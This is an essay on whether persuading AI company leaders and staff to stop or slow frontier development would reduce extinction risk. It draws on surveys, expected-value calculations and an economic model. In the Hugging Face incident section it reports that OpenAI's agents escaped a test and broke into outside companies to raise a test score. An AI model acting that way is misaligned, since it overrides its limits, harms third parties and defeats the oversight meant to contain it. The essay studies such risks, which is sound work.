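# Can persuading the people who control AI development to stop reduce AI risk?

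## The strategy and the steps it depends on

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Several of them are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Some researchers, including some who work at these companies, think such a system could escape human control and kill everyone. The usual responses are regulation and technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend). A smaller group has argued for going directly to the people who run, staff and fund the companies, explaining the danger, and asking them to stop.

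The argument for persuading the people who control frontier AI to stop relies on self-preservation. There are only a few of them, and the catastrophe they risk would kill them too, so understanding the danger should be enough to make them stop, without any appeal to conscience. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compared this to eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without a treaty because hardly anyone would gain by it. Grace argued that if advanced AI is bad enough for whoever builds it, spreading good information could achieve much of the coordination needed, though irrational people and people with unusual values would remain a problem. *Letter to Heads of AI labs* (2025) appeals to self-preservation directly, telling fourteen named founders and executives that human extinction is far more likely than their winning the race.

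It is less clear how much those fourteen people control. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would produce a decent slow-down, but said she had little evidence for it. Executives and boards set budgets and can call off a training run, but they depend on researchers and on investors who pay for the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing to sell shares to the public in 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, which would give each of them many more owners to answer to. Governments can overrule all of these people. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying that China would not pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). None of the fourteen recipients runs a Chinese company, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek answer to their own government. Grace had already argued that if only fear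 of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so.

### Five steps

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an activity is supposed to produce its intended result. This one has five:

1. The person believes the message.
2. Believing it makes the person want to stop.
3. The person can stop the project.
4. Rivals stop too, or at least do not fill the gap.
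5. The time gained lowers the risk.

People who believe AI development is dangerous don't always stop working on it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, Axios reported. But Hubinger was still at the company and thought it was trying its best.

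If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For the whole chain to have a 50% chance, each step would need a probability of about 87%. The same multiplication applies to rival companies. If five companies matter and an advocate has an 80% chance of persuading each, the probability that all five stop is 0.8⁵, or about a third.

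These calculations assume that the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another. That is almost certainly false, and the true probability that every step succeeds could be higher or lower than the calculated one. If five companies each stop with probability 80%, they might all stop together 80% of the time because they all respond to the same event. But if exactly one of the five always sees an opportunity and keeps going, and each is equally likely to be that one, then they never all stop together, even though each company still stops 80% of the time.

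There is some reason for hope. Grace pointed out that people often coordinate without any agreement, because they have the same reasons or copy those around them. A frightening accident could change what AI developers believe, what they want and what their rivals do, all at once. Suppose an accident has a 50% chance of happening, and each of the five steps has a 90% chance of succeeding after an accident and a 10% chance without one. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, but all five succeed about 30% of the time, nearly ten times the 3% you would get by treating the steps as independent. An event of roughly this kind came in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause its own model training,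 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

However, advocates will probably persuade the most worried people first. If those people resign, less worried people will replace them, and if the most careful company stops, only less careful ones will remain. Early success therefore makes advocates more likely to fail to persuade the rivals. Critics of the strategy were making this point by 2022.

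Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer, whether or not the steps are independent, if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. But the product covers only one way persuasion could reduce risk. An executive who cannot stop the company may still be able to help pass a law.

### What delay is worth

The last step gets less attention than the others, perhaps because more time sounds obviously good. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Preparing for “The Talk” with AI projects*, made an early attempt to estimate how much a delay would help. He imagined a project having to choose between enlarging a powerful system and holding back to study it, and proposed preparing sympathetic insiders for that conversation with lists of known safety problems and even role-play. He guessed that a month's delay would increase the total amount of useful safety and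 policy work by 10%, because a month with the dangerous system already in hand is worth far more than an ordinary month. One reader objected that a project with a lead over its competitors has time to be careful, and that delay uses up the lead. Kokotajlo accepted that delay might sometimes be a mistake. By 2026 he no longer relied on insiders alone and was proposing that the United States and China agree to slow down, a plan covered in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

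Grace argued more broadly that a year's delay gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, and only a small fraction of them has to be spent on something useful. Alliances shift in a year, and public opinion can change faster than that. She contrasted this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In his view, restraint by every leading developer only postpones the disaster unless progress in hardware and software also stops. Grace replied that regulation and public distaste often slow a technology by much more than a year or two. She also left open the possibility that developers should save any delay for late in the process, if safety research works best on nearly dangerous systems and they can delay for only a limited time.

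AI development may have reached its late stage by 2026, since AI systems now do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warns that this figure overstates the real gain in productivity. The fear is that this becomes recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. If development is speeding up like this, a one-month pause delays more progress than it once did, and safety researchers, who use the same tools, can get more done during it. But a rival that keeps going also gains more in that month.

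### Four kinds of stopping

"Stop" can mean several quite different requests, and a person who refuses one may grant another.

In a unilateral stop, one company halts development whatever its rivals do. It needs no outsider's agreement, but its effect depends on what the rivals do. Companies have stopped briefly. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what the company called "real competitive cost". Standing promises have been less reliable. Fortune reported that in February 2026 Anthropic scrapped the central commitment of its safety policy, a promise never to train a system without adequate safeguards.

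Four months later the same company favoured a conditional stop. Anthropic would slow down or pause only if its rivals verifiably did the same, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* (2026). This promise is easy to make, because it requires no action until companies and countries can check on one another. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) identifies such checking as a requirement of any collective slowdown, but nobody has yet built the means to do it.

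Since 2026, the companies themselves have used the word "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing development without ending it. That July, more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, but not to start one now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), thought this restraint was why so many people could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he quotes, thought the statement played down the danger. Their disagreement affects how useful the extra time would be. Going slower helps if the problem is that safety work lags behind development. But Soares thinks no amount of oversight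 can contain a self-improving superintelligence, and if he is right, the extra time should be used to decide not to build one.

Finally, an executive can keep building and ask for binding rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did this in an essay at the end of November 2026. He backed legislation on testing and audits, wrote that no one should rely on self-regulation as a complete solution, and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). This request depends on a legislature acting instead of a project halting, and on the executive meaning it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, noted in September that technology companies have long endorsed rules in public while paying lobbyists to oppose them, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits, Axios reported.

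### Persuasion, pressure and whom to approach

Persuasion changes what someone believes or wants, by argument or evidence. Pressure changes the consequences of an act, through publicity, law, strikes or lost business, without changing the person's beliefs. Grace listed the two separately among the ways to slow AI. One is to convince researchers and funders to stop, and the other is to get them to stop even if they disagree, by negotiation, payment or public reproof. Pressure skips the first step in the chain, but people who still want to build will look for ways around it.

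In 2022 the pseudonymous writer lc made the case for approaching researchers. lc observed that Israel, in addition to using missile defence, tries to delay Iran's nuclear programme, partly by persuading scientists to defect, and values every day of delay. People who expected AI to kill everyone, lc argued, were making almost no comparable effort to get top researchers to stop, even by peaceful means. lc had made one attempt, with EleutherAI, a non-profit collective that released large language models openly. Most of its members already agreed that advanced AI was dangerous. After an hour or so of polite argument, some conceded that publishing a particular technical post had been a bad idea, and some admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing impressive work whatever the danger. The group did more safety research afterwards, but it had already talked about doing so, and lc claimed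 only to feel that the conversation had helped.

Leo Gao, one of the people in that 2022 argument, did not leave the field after it. By July 2026 he worked at OpenAI and had signed the pacing statement. His reason, which Mowshowitz quotes, was that no company would stop alone, so all of them had to slow down together.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, warned in a reply to lc that a researcher who hears "screw you for hastening the apocalypse" will reject the accusation, and will later reject better arguments as something he has already heard and dismissed. Byrnes wanted advocates to treat developers as future allies, but allowed more bluntness with people who already accept the danger, such as those at EleutherAI. He offered no data, but the mechanism is familiar, and if he is right, pressure can reduce the goodwill that persuasion needs. Grace was less worried. She argued that most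 researchers do not want to destroy the world, so asking them for caution is hardly hostile, and that people with no friendships in the industry to protect can do the asking. The dispute has continued, with a reader of *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* objecting that enmity is often one-sided and that the side that declines to notice it may be worse off.

The strategy also depends on choosing whom to persuade. John Wentworth and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on AI safety, debated this in early 2023. Wentworth compared the task to selling software to hospitals, where a sensible vendor finds out who makes the purchasing decision at each hospital and calls that person instead of buying general advertising. He thought 80% of the value lay in working out which people had to make which decisions, and he warned that a company's nominal leaders often do not control the important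 ones. Larsen agreed about the value of reaching decision-makers but thought ordinary staff were worth reaching too. He believed that OpenAI had about a hundred employees and that good thinking among them would therefore reach its leaders. He imagined a junior employee noticing during a training run that a model was rapidly becoming superhuman, halting the run and taking the evidence to the leadership. The leaders would then warn DeepMind, and both companies would stop.

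Wentworth conceded that a hundred people was few enough to talk to all of them. That no longer fits OpenAI, which had 10,473 employees listed on LinkedIn in July 2026, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces. Wentworth also thought that incentives overwhelm what individuals want as a company grows, so he preferred requests that a company could not breach without anyone being able to see it. An outsider can tell when a company publishes a new technique, whereas staff under pressure to release a product can learn to game a safety test.

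He also did not think that reaching the right person was enough. Elon Musk was one of the first prominent people to accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and he responded by helping to found OpenAI.

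## Whether argument and experience change the minds of AI developers

Many of the people this strategy targets already say in public that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In 2015, shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei has given a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects these remarks.

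Company staff sounded at least as worried in 2026. That September, Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. These people chose to speak up, so their estimates don't show how common such views are. But if ignorance of the risk were the main obstacle to stopping, Marks should have found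 senior staff less worried than junior staff.

Some leaders have also heard the case in person from its best-known proponents. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* that they spoke to Altman and Elon Musk before the two helped found OpenAI, and told them that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger, but all three men went ahead. This is one side's recollection, but it suggests that a clear explanation from a well-informed person was not enough to dissuade them.

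Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. An executive who puts the risk at 10% has accepted a much weaker claim, and may also think that the company's own safety work will lower the risk. Inside a lab, a 10% estimate can also be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The first step, persuading leaders of the danger, may therefore not have succeeded yet. Advocates mostly need to move leaders from "this might kill us" to "this probably will, and our plan won't prevent it".

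### What happened when people heard the arguments

The most encouraging evidence for advocates comes from interviews that the researcher Vael Gates conducted with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT. Nearly all of them were chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes the interviews as conversations of 40 to 60 minutes built around arguments about the risks of advanced AI. The researchers were split on two of these arguments, that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

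That is a large effect for an hour's conversation, if the self-reports are accurate. The interviews had no comparison group, and people may give generous answers to an interviewer they like. Of the 55 researchers who discussed whether they would work on alignment, only 13 showed some interest, even though Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Asking researchers to work on alignment is also asking far less than that they give up a career in AI.

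In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) then had 28 machine-learning researchers rate eight written or recorded introductions to AI safety. The researchers most liked a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and least liked a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence from people who build AI. They rated how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each piece, but not whether it changed their estimate of the risk. One commenter pointed out that the best-liked pieces tended to stress extinction less. The material that developers like best may therefore give them little reason to stop.

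For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, and randomly assigned each to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They shifted slightly towards concern, but Field could not show that any of the texts had an effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study would probably have detected only a large effect. The result counts against the hope that a well-chosen article will change experts' minds, but because the reading took less than five minutes, it is little evidence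 about longer contact with the arguments.

Longer exposure to the arguments changed some minds at Harvard in March 2026, though not those of the people who matter most here. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience before and after an hour-long event at which Soares presented his case and Greg Kestin, a physicist, put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Much of the increase came from people new to the subject. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who described their knowledge of the arguments as expert, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

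Two people are far too few to show that the event backfired with experts, and Soares was not a neutral investigator. Still, the gradient is what you would expect if an argument is most persuasive the first time someone hears it, and the head of an AI company has heard this one many times.

Forecasters have put far more effort into settling the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest in which 169 people argued about long-term risks, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The organisers hoped that the two groups would converge, but they didn't, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts.

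In spring 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. It reported that the worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that missing information could not explain the gap, since both sides had taken in a lot of new information and opposing opinion without changing their views much.

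To move from 0.12% to the worried group's 20%, a sceptic's odds of catastrophe would have to rise from about 1:832 to 1:4. By Bayes' rule, that takes evidence about 208 times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. A few weeks of discussion will rarely supply such strong evidence. The two sides were somewhat closer over longer periods, and some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Their disagreement is therefore partly about speed.

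On 38 questions from the original tournament that had an answer by mid-2025, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate.

### How common the worry is

AI Impacts, a research group Katja Grace co-founded, has repeatedly asked published AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% in 2022 and again in 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT. The 2023 mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part because he thought the questions presupposed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

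AI researchers rarely mention extinction when asked an open question about what worries them most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers, in which about 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% who named malicious use. When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% thought that the benefits were greater or that the two balanced.

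The two results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Neither survey is strong evidence about frontier companies in late 2026, since more than three-quarters of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations and most of them answered before the recent jump in AI's abilities. Still, respondents who thought human-level general AI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). As a group they were also more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible, so convincing people that AI will be immensely powerful may not make them want less of it.

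Experts still had no dominant concern about AI in 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their top three concerns for the years to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier companies and four who had left such companies. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Everyone interviewed at a frontier company described regular internal discussion of AI that improves itself, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that raising the subject at a university risked getting you "derided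 for being a bit of a crackpot". Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk, so the exact proportions mean little. But the contrast suggests that teaching the basic arguments could change more minds in universities than in the companies this strategy needs to reach.

Field's earlier survey supports the first half of that. Of the experts he surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew such ideas were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", against 41% of the rest. Field plausibly concluded that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about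 these ideas. The link was also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

### Belief without action

Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A person who is thinking clearly could hold these reasons, while other explanations suppose that the person's thinking has gone wrong.

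Motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion that suits them, is the most obvious candidate explanation for why AI developers don't change their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker whose work helped people dispute that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and Thomas Midgley, who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. They also note that AI researchers now say China will build superintelligence if they don't, an argument the researchers didn't make when OpenAI began in 2015. It looks like an excuse because it came after the decision to build AI, but Chinese AI was also much less competitive then.

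Altman's public positions are similarly hard to interpret. He asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, and later told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Either OpenAI's growing commercial interests or an honest change of mind about how dangerous the models were would explain the shift.

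Habituation is a less insulting explanation, and anaesthesia provides a good precedent. According to a history cited by Yudkowsky and Soares, between 1 and 10 patients were dying per 10,000 encounters by the 1950s. The death rate stayed near that level for more than two decades, over a hundred times higher than it later became. Anaesthetists studied safety throughout, but they had grown used to a rate that looked good compared with the rest of medicine. It fell after they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards in the 1980s. AI researchers may have similarly grown used to exchanging double-digit estimates of extinction. Structural engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously in fifty years. A 10% risk of extinction is ten thousand times higher than that, and the outcome is far worse.

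If habituation is the problem, comparisons of this kind should help, because they give people a different standard to judge themselves by. But anaesthetists could count patient deaths to see whether a new rule worked, and nobody can measure a rule's effect on extinction risk that way.

Developers' optimism about their own plans probably matters too. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that founders of all kinds overrate their chances, and that people who thought aligning superintelligence was as hard as launching a rocket did not found OpenAI. An optimistic developer can accept every general argument about the danger and still think their own company is an exception. Advocates would then do better to ask for the details of the developer's plan than to repeat the general arguments.

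Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that none of this is quite enough, and that many leaders accept the argument without feeling it. What people say in public can differ from what they tell themselves, and both can differ from what they expect. The main example they give is Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They find no grief, horror or urge to act in it. They think such talk made the speaker sound visionary, at a time when it could also attract funding.

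They present this as a guess, and it is hard to check because it infers what people feel from how they talk. Plenty of people joke about deaths they fully expect. But it predicts more clearly than the other explanations do that another argument should have little effect on such a person and a vivid experience should have a large one.

### Why developers may think the risk is manageable

A developer who keeps building AI may simply have considered the evidence and concluded that things will probably be fine. Kestin offered Soares one argument for this view at Harvard. He said that today's language models learn from human writing, so they may be much better able to understand what people value than the AI systems that earlier theorists worried about.

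Nolan reports that company executives also say more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time, although their failures can be more serious. The executives hope these models will help work out how to make their successors safe. Several of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 expected engineers to solve alignment in the normal course of development, or to catch bad behaviour in testing before release. Others thought alignment need not be perfect, because people aren't perfectly aligned with one another either. One frontier-company scientist told Field and colleagues that self-improvement seemed to him to be gradual and already under way. If he is right, there should be time to notice problems and correct them.

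These reasons are serious, and they draw on years of experience with systems that mostly do what people ask. Whether they apply to a system that could overpower its makers depends on whether that experience carries over. Soares and Yudkowsky think it does not, because people could not recover from the first failure of such a system. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, holds a similar view. Axios reports that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. But he evidently thinks it is worth working from inside the company to prevent that.

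An appeal to take the danger seriously won't persuade a developer who sincerely believes the risk is manageable, because that developer already takes it seriously. Evidence that current safety methods fail in high-stakes situations would be more relevant.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which are models that can carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped. Axios reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, to try to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to attack a real company.

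The breach began inside a test, which counts directly against the hope that testing will catch dangerous behaviour before it reaches the outside world. It also fits the theoretical prediction that an AI system will bypass human limits to pursue an ordinary goal. An optimist can answer that the breach was a timely warning, since the damage was limited and OpenAI paused some of its work in response.

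Altman's reaction is the best single piece of evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation. Eleven years after calling superhuman AI perhaps the greatest threat to humanity, he said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden around" its new abilities. But he was talking about a security breach and society's ability to adapt, and he didn't say in either remark that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

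OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in early September. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and that racing at all costs seemed absurd "once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as Axios quotes him. His use of "internalizes" comes close to the distinction that Yudkowsky and Soares draw.

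It's hard to say how much of this the incident caused. On June 4, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a global pause. In April it had revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. AI was also visibly speeding up its own development. Without a poll of the same developers before and after July, one can't separate the effect of the breach from that of the other things that frightened them, or from the encouragement of seeing colleagues voice their fears in the staff statement on pacing.

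The experience produced support for going slower. Nolan reports that on August 28, less than six weeks after disclosing the breach, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. So even a danger that leaders say they have felt has not yet persuaded them to stop.

Experience can also reassure developers, because the models they work with behave well on most days and breaches are rare. One researcher told Field and colleagues that insiders had seen years of arguments about what AI could not do proved false. That makes rapid progress easier to believe in, but it could also lead them to discount sceptics and critics in general. If more accidents follow and each stays small, developers may come to see them as sad events that nobody could have foreseen, as the anaesthetists saw deaths.

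An accident probably changes more minds when people already have a theory that it confirms. Someone who knows the argument about instrumental convergence sees the Hugging Face breach as an early case of a general problem, while someone who has never heard it might see a badly configured test environment and ask for a better one. If so, the early arguments may have had more effect than the studies could detect, and the weeks after an accident are advocates' best chance to persuade developers who already know the arguments.

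## Whether a person acting from self-interest would stop

*Letter to Heads of AI labs*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, uses probability estimates to argue that superintelligence is a bad bet for the person who builds it. The writer puts the chance of superintelligence arriving by 2030 at 25%. If it does arrive, the writer estimates a 30% chance that it kills everyone and a 40% chance that the winner of the race becomes permanent world dictator, with the recipient having a one-in-three chance of being that winner. Together, these estimates give the recipient a 7.5% chance of being killed, a 3.3% chance of ruling the world, and a 6.7% chance of living under someone else's dictatorship.

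The 25% multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it doesn't affect the result. Once superintelligence arrives, the recipient's chance of winning is a third of 40%, or about 13%. Extinction is therefore more likely than winning only for someone who puts the risk of extinction above 13%. Amodei's range for a catastrophe, 10 to 25%, includes values below and above that threshold.

Comparing the two probabilities also settles the matter only if ruling the world is about as good as extinction is bad. The letter leaves almost no probability for the future that AI executives say they are building, in which AI goes well and nobody becomes dictator. The writer mentions abundance and immortality as reasons to want superintelligence, but the calculation can include them only within a 7.5% chance of "unknown unknown" outcomes. The writer admits that the numbers are "non-robust guesswork" and urges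 recipients to put in their own, but some recipients' numbers would favour building.

One reader objected that quitting the race would reduce the recipient's chance of becoming dictator to zero, and asked how it would reduce the chance of extinction. The writer answered that a former company head could spend all their time warning everyone they knew, or run for office to get a pause, but conceded that the letter had no detailed plan for this.

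### When others build anyway

Appeals to self-preservation tend to confuse the choice of whether anyone builds superintelligence with the choice of whether to take part in building it. More often, other people will build it anyway, and a person decides only whether to take part.

Suppose that an ordinary life is worth 1 to this person, death is worth 0, and life in a future where AI goes well is worth 1.2. Taking part in building AI adds 0.03 to the value of that future, in money or standing. If everyone builds AI, there is a 20% chance that everyone dies. If this person alone stops, the risk falls to 19%.

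| What happens | Chance of survival | Value of surviving | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone builds, including this person | 80% | 1.23 | 0.984 |
| This person stops alone | 81% | 1.2 | 0.972 |

The person wants everyone to stop and would vote for it, but still does better by continuing. Stopping alone benefits the person only if it cuts the risk by more than two percentage points, because 82% of 1.2 is 0.984. Few individuals could expect to have that much effect. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an OpenAI researcher who reasons that OpenAI will probably destroy the world even if the researcher leaves, that Google would do it if OpenAI closed, and that the salary is excellent in the meantime. They see some truth in this explanation but think that cynics overstate it.

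Moving an executive from thinking AI might kill us to thinking it probably will changes the calculation a lot. Someone who puts the risk at 95% hardly expects to enjoy the extra 0.03, so stopping alone is in their interest if it cuts the risk by just over an eighth of a percentage point. If resigning has no direct effect on the risk but might lead everyone else to stop, someone who puts the risk at 20% would need a 60% chance of that to justify resigning, while someone who puts it at 95% would need only a 0.2% chance.

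The effect is weaker if the rewards come early, as salaries and fame do. If the person gets the 0.03 whether or not everyone dies later, stopping alone has to cut the risk by 2.5 percentage points to be in their interest, however high the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 95% would then need about a 3% chance of setting off a general stop, which is still far less than 60%.

These numbers are made up, and the value of the good future matters most. At a 20% risk, ignoring any reward for taking part, a self-interested person should prefer a general stop only if life after AI goes well is worth less than 1.25 ordinary lives. At a 50% risk, the limit is two ordinary lives. Someone who expects much more than that from AI won't want even a general stop.

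### How much risk is worth taking for wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest case, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should start using AI. But a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and they should stop once it is worth ten times their annual consumption.

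When people should stop depends on the utility function, which describes how much wellbeing each level of consumption brings. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than this. If the coefficient of risk aversion, a standard measure of that decline, is 2 instead of 1, people should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI's annual risk is 2%, they should never start using it under either assumption.

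The difference arises because wellbeing has an upper limit when the coefficient is 2. In Jones's units, an average American's wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Wellbeing is therefore 6 now and would approach 7 as consumption grew without limit, an improvement of about 17%. So the value of 1.2 in the worked example is not especially low if AI offers only money.

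Jones points out that rich people should be less willing to gamble because they gain less from consuming more. Even with logarithmic utility, the 1% annual risk is a bad bet for anyone who already consumes more than 55 times the average, or about $2.2 million a year. The founders of large AI companies, who are among the people advocates want to persuade, can presumably afford that. Unless they expect their fortunes to grow much faster than the economy, more consumption is a poor selfish reason for them to risk death.

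The prospect of a longer life justifies taking much more risk than the prospect of higher consumption. In a second version of the model, AI has a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. With a coefficient of 2, people should accept up to a 4.9% risk for 10% growth and only 7.1% even for infinite consumption. If the AI that brings 10% growth also halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Extra years of life offset the risk of death directly, and their value doesn't level off as the value of extra consumption does.

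Jones leaves out waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) added a pause to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was best in some cases.

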